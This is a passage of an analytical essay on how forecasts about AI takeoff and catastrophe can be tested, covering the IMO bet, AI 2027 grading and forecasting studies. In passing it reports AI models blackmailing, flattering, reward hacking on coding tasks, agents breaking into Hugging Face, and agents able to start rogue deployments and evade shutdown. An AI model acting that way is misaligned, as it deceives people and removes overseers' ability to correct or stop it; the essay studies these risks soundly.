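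Adoption figures for 2026 mostly look gradual. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to census data cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If the share keeps rising by four points every eight months, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it follows the usual S-shaped curve, it will reach half in about three and a half years.

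McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among programmers. Coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent with AI, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent.

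The best-known critics are the writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), they objected that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. The objection is fair against any measure that counts only what firms officially adopt. It is weaker against the claim that effects on output arrive slowly, a claim that the figures for profits and software releases support.

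Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that by "normal" they did not mean that AI's effects would be small or predictable. They also agreed, in a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it in the near future. Given that concession, slow adoption of today's AI is evidence about how the next several years will go, but not about what would happen once AI could do nearly everything people do.

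Slow adoption elsewhere also does little to limit an AI company that uses AI in its own research. The company doesn't have to persuade a cautious customer, retrain another firm's staff or wait for a regulator. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were not a product anyone had bought. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an attempt to impose a limit on speed that the market doesn't. The share of American firms that use a chatbot is weaker evidence about restraint at this stage than whether other companies adopt such a wait and whether Anthropic lengthens its own towards the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends.

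## What each view predicts in the near term

Either side could say afterwards that its view had allowed for the intrusion at Hugging Face and the pauses that followed. A better test would use events to which the two sides gave different odds beforehand. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares can't offer such a test because their theory is only about what a superintelligence would do. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues call the theory functionally unfalsifiable.

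The critics ask that the forecast follow from a theory that other evidence supports. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that models as able as today's would be easy to make friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with both.

The complaint about the record is more damaging, if accurate. Suppose friendly models had an 80 per cent chance under one theory and a 20 per cent chance under another. Observing friendly models would be compatible with both theories, but would favour the first by 4 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares could keep such evidence from counting against their theory only by showing that they would have given friendly models a high probability in advance.

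The essay weakens its main charge, though, by saying that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that is right, the theory is testable and has some evidence against it. If the theory predicts nothing about current models, the absence of plots doesn't count against it.

The evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer for their view has a similar problem. They list blackmail by Claude Opus 4, flattery by ChatGPT and the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, and say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person. S.K. replies that some models' obsession with spirals is not distinctly human. Without a definition of "alien" agreed in writing beforehand, each side can classify the cases to suit itself.

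Cheating on coding tasks, another item on the list, was foreseeable without either theory. A commenter under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues cites the 1998 paper *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. The researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew such cases could have expected later AIs to exploit badly designed rewards.

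### What follows from a lack of predictions

One reply to the charge is that some real dangers have no early signs. Another commenter under the repost argues that certain behaviours will not appear, or will be trivial to counter, until AI is very capable. On this view, it is silly to answer a logical argument about the future by saying that nobody has observed its conclusion.

That is correct, but confidence in the conclusion still needs a basis. An engineer can predict that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, even if it shows no sign of strain, because other people have tested how steel breaks. Barnett and colleagues are asking for this kind of support. A logical argument can't replace it, because the conclusion is no better supported than the premises. One premise here is that training controls an AI's aims only loosely, and researchers can test that on current models.

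A second reply is that if two theories imply the same odds for everything people can observe before an AI is able to take over, no such observation can favour either theory. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 would then be no evidence that developers will go on correcting AI successfully. This reasoning is sound, and it means that an opponent's lack of predictions does not support one's own view. But it applies only where the theories agree about the near term. Barnett and colleagues could say that they considered greater control over models more likely than Yudkowsky and Soares did. The record would then favour them somewhat, but they would have to stop calling the rival theory untestable.

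The third reply, that a lack of predictions is a reason for wide uncertainty, seems the best. It counts heavily against a book whose title says that everyone dies, and equally against anyone who is confident of safety because of experience with systems that could not take over. Wide uncertainty need not mean even odds, and it can still matter a great deal for decisions. S.K. argues that an AI with a 20 per cent chance of committing genocide would not be worth building even if the other 80 per cent were utopia. Much of the practical case for caution would therefore remain even if near-certain doom were refuted.

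### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find events that they would predict differently. Yudkowsky proposed several that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a $10 trillion training run, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and a world economy that doubles within four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect a training run of that size until people had already faced the main danger from AI. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended.

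In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about whether an AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own odds as under 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as over 16 per cent. Christiano also gave AI less than a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Both men thought gold unlikely, so that result would favour Yudkowsky's view only because he had given it higher odds.

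Christiano also wrote that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent. For the first change to be reasonable, gold would have to be about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff will be sudden as if it won't. If no AI won, his probability of a sudden takeoff should have fallen only from 30 to about 28 per cent, because he already expected that result. With an 8 per cent chance of gold, he should have expected his estimate to move by about three percentage points in one direction or the other, so the question had a low value of information even though it resolved clearly.

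Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model worked under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both companies' models scored 35 points out of 42. Christiano later confirmed the result for an online prediction market.

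Neither model solved problem 6, which was the hardest under the rule in Christiano's post. He had said that a gold medal without the hardest problems would change his mind in the same direction but by less, so even by his own standard the move to 50 per cent would be too large.

The choice of problems also mattered. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by the US team's coach. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. By May, a Google model had already solved an American olympiad problem rated 30. The IMO normally has two hard problems, but that year it had only one, so a gold medal required less than usual. Epoch AI sees the main advance as reliability, because the models got one submission each and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

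Christiano had warned in advance that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated theorem proving. There was also no real trend to extrapolate. One commenter who took Yudkowsky's side of the bet said he did so for different reasons, and believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16 per cent. The result therefore supports the views of anyone who expected fast progress in mathematics, including people who expect a gradual takeoff.

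Progress towards gold looked fairly gradual. A specialised Google system had solved four of the six problems in 2024, one year before the general models solved five. The result may matter more as evidence that the future is hard to predict, which was also part of Yudkowsky's view. A forecaster who had been as confident as Christiano should probably take a wider range of outcomes seriously, including sudden takeoff.

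### Money before powerful AI

Christiano said the bet had little bearing on some questions, including whether heavy investment would come before any sudden acceleration. Defenders of the gradual view count such investment as evidence for their side. They expect weaker AI to earn enormous sums before AI gradually becomes useful enough to transform the economy, whereas weaker AI might earn very little if transformative AI arrives suddenly.

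Suppose someone who expects a sudden takeoff thinks annual AI revenue could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion before the takeoff, with each tenfold range equally likely. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. OpenAI's had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Together that is over $100 billion, a level this person gave a one-in-three chance of being reached. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff would have been nearly certain that revenue would get that high at some point. The likelihood ratio is then about 3 in favour of the gradual view, enough to raise confidence in it from 50 to 75 per cent.

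The answer depends heavily on the invented range. It was always fairly obvious that imperfect AI could do some paid work, such as rough translation, so the bottom of the range deserved little weight. If the range had started at $10 billion, the ratio would be only 1.5 and confidence would rise to 60 per cent. Yudkowsky's forecast was about world output, and $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of that. Revenue of this size is therefore evidence against a version of the sudden view in which AI stays commercially unimportant until the end, but it is hardly evidence against the claim that ordinary growth continues until then.

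AI revenue would be stronger evidence if it kept rising while people still did most AI research. If it reached $10 trillion a year under those conditions, weaker AI would already have changed the world a great deal, as Christiano expects, and that would be strong evidence against the sudden view.

### A new kind of algorithm

All this assumes that the AI now earning money is an early form of the AI that will matter. Byrnes (2025) disagrees in *Foom & Doom 1*. He doesn't think language models will ever be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, whatever developers add to them. He expects somebody to discover a different algorithm, closer to the brain's, that can do this.

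Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. Like Yudkowsky, he points out how little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and he adds that the brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with that one design have developed farming, science and rockets, and they can learn industrial design without needing a new kind of brain for it. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that developers are compensating with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

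He guesses that training a human-level AI of the new kind would take about one consumer graphics card. He expects perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research between its first impressive results and superintelligence. A company with a thousand researchers could in principle do 30 person-years of research in eleven days. He therefore expects a very sudden takeoff, before anyone has put the new AI to use, even if AI never improves itself. Developers relying on the patching strategy would then have years of incident reports about language models, but hardly any about the system that could take over.

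One objection is that companies are spending billions on AI and would have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that people could have had years earlier. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that might have a short proof, but one so hard to find that nobody has found it despite a million-dollar prize.

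The brain is good evidence that a much more efficient algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that the first version anyone builds will be within 30 person-years of superintelligence. Early versions might have flaws that take years to fix, as early aeroplanes did, and developers would then have time to study them. Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years is, as he says, a guess, and most of the case for a sudden takeoff depends on it. Someone could agree with him that a new algorithm will be found and still expect the takeoff to last several years.

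His argument nonetheless limits what revenue can show. Suppose a forecaster gives a gradual takeoff 70 per cent, a sudden one from today's methods 15 per cent, and a sudden one from a new algorithm 15 per cent. If $100 billion of revenue is a third as likely before a sudden takeoff from today's methods as in the other two cases, seeing it lowers the total for a sudden takeoff from 30 to 22 per cent. If the revenue counted equally against both kinds of sudden takeoff, the total would fall to about 13 per cent. Most of the 22 per cent is for a takeoff from a new algorithm, the kind Byrnes describes, which more revenue from language models would never rule out.

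Byrnes says that language models won't reach superintelligence and that people will probably find out quite soon whether he is right, so his theory is falsifiable. If a language model built a billion-dollar company by itself, he would be wrong about something central. A plateau in language models' abilities would give him only limited support, because people who expect no powerful AI of any kind for decades would also have predicted it.

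### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project made more detailed predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It describes AI progress from 2025 onwards, including a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that in the scenario's first year the quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

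| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of the first $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent depends on how they weighted the measures. A simple average of the predictions gave 75 per cent and the median was 84 per cent, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, because they care more about what AI can do with a given amount of compute. They put METR's time horizons at 104 per cent of the predicted pace using the trajectory from their 2025 model, and at 66 per cent using the one in their published graph, which contained an error. Faults in the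 test may also explain some of the shortfall in coding. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that most of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

Later figures have been closer to the scenario. The scenario's leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue in 2026, and Anthropic had passed that level by August. Members of the project have since judged that revenue is further ahead of the scenario than it was at the first grading, and that valuation roughly matches the scenario.

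Lifland and Kokotajlo turned the grade into a forecast by lengthening the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so takeoff begins in late 2027. By the same calculation, the end of 2027 becomes mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

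Stretching the calendar works only if one number describes the pace both before and after AI takes over AI research. But the later pace depends on r, the return on research effort, which the earlier trend doesn't show. So even if a scenario is right about every year before a break, people may learn nothing from that about the years after. Lifland and Kokotajlo partly accept this, since they doubt that even data for all of 2026 will let anyone say with much confidence whether takeoff begins in 2027.

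*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the leading company races ahead with a misaligned AI, and in the other it slows down. Both endings follow the same chapters on 2025, so even if every prediction for that year were correct, that would not be evidence about which ending is more likely.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. It gives Lifland and Mechanize, the company that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded, as an example. The grading was still worth doing, because the project published numbers that could be proved wrong and its members moved their own forecasts to later dates during 2025.

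### Observations that would separate the views

Each observation in the table should be more probable on one view than on another. "Stated" means the people named gave odds or said which way they leaned. "Inferred" means the difference follows from their arguments, though they have not endorsed it. The table omits a fall in misbehaviour during testing because Yudkowsky and Soares could expect it as readily as Barnett and colleagues do.

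| Observation | Higher odds | Lower odds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 (this happened) | Yudkowsky, over 16% | Christiano, under 8% | Stated |
| World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Christiano, about two in three | Yudkowsky, no figure | Stated |
| A language model founds a company and takes it to $1 billion a year without human help | People who expect language models to reach superintelligence | Byrnes, who expects it never to happen | Stated by Byrnes, otherwise inferred |
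| AI revenue passes $1 trillion a year while people still lead most AI research | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Inferred |
| A new kind of algorithm takes a large company over two years to get from its first impressive results to human level | Christiano | Byrnes | Inferred |
| An AI that can resist control in some situations misbehaves seriously, and people still manage to correct it | Barnett and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares | Stated by Barnett and colleagues, otherwise inferred |
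| Models from several developers separately acquire the same harmful aim, one with no human precedent | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues | Inferred |

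## How much forecasters learn from near-term questions

Observations that ought to distinguish between two views are useful only if people would change their minds after seeing them. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people how much the answers to near-term questions would change their estimates of the risk from AI. It has also checked whether people who forecast the near term well have different long-term views from other forecasters.

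In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Eleven were concerned researchers who worked on AI safety or knew AI well. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration because opponents worked together to find out what would bring their views closer. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

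The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason for the gap.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible questions, nearly all to be answered by 2030. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four that were worded more carefully. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how high they would consider the risk if it was.

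### Measuring what an answer is worth

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues needed to measure how much someone expects to learn from an answer. In their example, Alice thinks a catastrophe is 20 per cent likely. She gives a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28 per cent. If it doesn't, her estimate has to fall to about 15.7 per cent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20 per cent.

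Call the catastrophe U and a positive answer C. The value of information is then

P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U|not-C), P(U))

where D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the estimate stays the same, and it gives a move of a given size more weight when the old probability is close to zero. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's move to 28 per cent scores 0.0080 and her move to 15.7 per cent scores 0.0027. The average of these scores, weighted by 35 and 65 per cent, gives the question a value of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question provides about 2.1 per cent of the maximum.

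That figure makes the expected change look smaller than it is, because for small moves D is roughly proportional to the square of the move. Alice expects her estimate to move by 5.6 percentage points in one direction or the other, compared with 32 if she learned the answer outright. Several such questions can also have a larger combined effect. If she had three with otherwise unrelated answers, and all three came out negative, her estimate would fall from 20 to about 9 per cent. By her own odds, the chance of that is 28 per cent.

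### Which questions would move people

The table gives the value of some of the questions to the median participant in each group, as a share of the maximum.

| By 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and stay at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
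| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade being shut down | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
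| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is sensible, since those people would presumably have a good reason, but the question doesn't identify that reason, so it is little help to anyone designing a test. The sceptics' other choices mostly concern demonstrated dangers, while the concerned group gives more weight to progress in alignment.

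The question about economic growth did badly partly because of its threshold. Some participants pointed out that the US had grown by over 4 per cent a year in the late 1990s, so similar growth would not surprise them much. A more extreme question, whether growth would exceed 15 per cent in any year before 2070, was worth far more to the concerned group (8.9 per cent of the maximum for its median member), but the answer might come decades too late to guide a strategy.

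Participants also differed a lot within each group. The answer to their own best question would be worth 5.3 per cent of the maximum to the median concerned participant and 9.5 per cent to the median sceptic. For someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent, a question worth about 5 per cent might have a 20 per cent chance of a positive answer. A positive answer would lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent, and a negative one would raise it to 29.7 per cent. The values for best questions are probably a little high, because the largest of several dozen quick guesses is likely to be an overestimate.

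### One point of a 23-point gap

The question about METR narrowed the gap between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant and illustrate the result with the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2 per cent and Yael at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR reports that AI has the three abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake only to 0.22, so the gap would widen. If it doesn't, Yael would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

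Yael put the chance of a positive answer at 31.5 per cent and Blake put it at 15 per cent. Using a compromise probability of about 22 per cent, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should close about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

Even that point depends on the compromise. With Yael's own odds, the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, because her current estimate already equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold afterwards, and Blake's estimate hardly changes. The gap shrinks on average only if a positive answer is less likely than she thinks. By the same arithmetic, the concerned group's best question is the worst one for reducing disagreement. Sceptics think the alignment researchers are unlikely to change their minds, and if the researchers don't, the concerned group will become more worried while the sceptics' views stay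 the same.

METR's risk report from early 2026 found that AI agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not yet make them hard to shut down, which is close to the third ability in the question. A positive answer by the end of 2030 therefore looks much more likely than the 1 per cent chance the median sceptic gave it. After a positive answer, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1 per cent. The median concerned participant would stay at 25 per cent, so the two would still be 24 points apart.

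### Why 2030 settles so little

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why forecasters may learn little from near-term questions. The years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent also can't expect it to move far, because a more than 10 per cent chance of it later exceeding 1 per cent would mean it should already be higher. And people may interpret the same answer differently. One sceptic thought that METR might find the three abilities in a form too weak to cause harm.

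The groups also agree about more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. Their median estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If the dispute is largely about whether that change takes decades or centuries, a few years of evidence may leave much of it unresolved.

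The sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this might be more a matter of necessity than taste, because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory.

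The low value of information found for near-term questions is weak evidence for a break, because both people who expect a break and people who expect four centuries of gradual change would predict it. The values are also only participants' judgements about what they would find convincing. If participants failed to see why a result mattered, they would have given it a value of zero, however closely it was connected to the outcome.

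The best questions may also be ones nobody thought of. The study valued questions one at a time, so it can't show how much several surprising answers together would change people's forecasts.

### Better questions from interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then usually named an event by about 2030 that would raise their estimate a lot and was at least 10 per cent likely. Next, they imagined that this event had happened and looked for a later one that would raise their estimate further. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram of how the chance of extinction changes depending on whether each event happens.

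The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these judgements, and those of colleagues standing in for concerned experts, to choose a smaller set. The superforecasters then spent about twenty minutes on each question in that set. They also judged ten AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, which the researchers chose mainly for popularity.

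Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the average question from the interviews was nine times as informative as the average question from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, it was eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The interview questions were worth little, even with a ninefold advantage over the platform questions. The best interview question for 2030 was worth 3.55 per cent of the maximum and the next best 1.68 per cent. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence, was worth 0.28 per cent. The difference is still useful to an organisation deciding what to ask forecasters, since good questions take no more effort to forecast than bad ones.

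The comparison favours the interviews in one respect. The researchers chose most of the interview questions partly for how informative they had seemed in the quick round, and the same eight people then scored them again. They chose the platform questions for popularity, which may reflect how much users care about the event itself. The factor of nine therefore reflects both the interviews and the selection. But the selection was not very good, since the quick round had eliminated the most informative question, worth 6.34 per cent, which the researchers later put back.

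With only eight judges, one person can also shift a question's average a lot. The best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, homes or jobs, or stop them from travelling or using the internet. Its average was high partly because one judge found it very informative. But it also came first for 2030 in a separate survey of experts, which is some reason to trust the result. Every question had at least one judge who would learn little or nothing from it.

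The question worth 6.34 per cent asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and be met with an ineffective response. On average, the eight would think extinction about 23 times as likely if this happened. The question is so informative because a yes would mean that most of the steps leading to extinction had already happened. A government that waited for that answer would learn a lot, but only after it had failed to respond well to a disaster. A less informative question with an earlier answer could be much more useful for testing a strategy.

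### How forecasts from 2022 turned out

Both of these studies asked what people expected to learn, but the Forecasting Research Institute has also compared forecasts with what happened. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The resolved questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

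Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest on which Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
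| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favours the experts' forecasts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, the four together would favour those forecasts by about 65 to 1. They clearly aren't independent, because AI that improves faster than expected will tend to beat forecasts on all four.

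The experts gave extinction by 2100 a 3 per cent chance, and the superforecasters gave it 0.38 per cent. The climate results are a reason for caution in concluding that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts had also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters had. Perhaps experts expect their own fields to move fast, which was right for AI and wrong for climate technology.

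The AI results weaken one argument from authority. Another commenter under the institute's summary of the 2023 study said that an argument's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions with answers within two years, and superforecasters gave the four AI results an average chance of only 9.7 per cent. They could still be right that extinction is very unlikely, but their earlier record is a weaker reason to think so.

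Most individual forecasters also did worse than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. These results give only limited support to the continuity view, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Simple rules are bound to do well on such questions, and they would do equally well right up to a break.

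### Accuracy and beliefs about the long run

Accuracy on the 38 questions had no significant correlation with people's estimates of long-run risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. This is the most important result for this debate. People who expect a discontinuity could say they predicted it, because skill at near-term forecasting doesn't help anyone forecast a future that works differently.

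The study could easily have missed a real relation by chance, though. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.3 with low estimates of AI risk, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores comes from skill and the rest from luck. The correlation between scores and low risk estimates would then be about 0.15, and a study of this size would miss it half the time. If there were no relation, the study would find no significant correlation 95 per cent of the time. A null result is therefore only 1.9 times as likely if there is no relation as it is if there is a relation of this size.

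The mix of questions makes the problem worse, because someone could be good at forecasting hydrogen prices and poor at forecasting AI. A score based only on the AI questions would be more relevant, but with so few results, luck would affect it even more.

Even a firm finding of no correlation between people's scores on near-term questions and their beliefs about extinction would not show that a break is coming, because nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are right. Good forecasters might disagree about extinction simply because there is little evidence, even if their skill would help them once there was more.

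More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters thought this 1 per cent likely and experts 9 per cent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

### Whether people change their minds as they expected

Nobody has yet properly tested whether forecasters update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, in which about 34 per cent said they had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said they had not and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. These are recollections, so they don't show whether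 anyone updated as much as they had predicted.

The 2023 study offers a little evidence that people may learn more from near-term events than they expect to, perhaps because a general change in the world affects them more than the answer to any single question. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, when GPT-4 had just come out. Three of them said this was partly because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, and one went from 60 to 30 per cent partly because attitudes had shifted. Yet to the median concerned participant, no question about regulation, treaties or an international pause was worth even 1 per cent of the maximum. The group's median estimate fell by five points in two months, while a negative answer to the METR question in 2030 would lower it by only about two.

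The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a panel that will repeatedly survey experts about AI progress, which could provide better evidence of how much forecasters learn from near-term questions. Before a benchmark result comes in, the institute could ask members how far a high score would bring forward their date for artificial general intelligence, then compare their answers with the dates they give in the next survey. If members predicted a five-year shift but moved their dates by only one year after a high score, the values in the earlier studies might be too high. Those values might be too low if members moved their dates more than they predicted.
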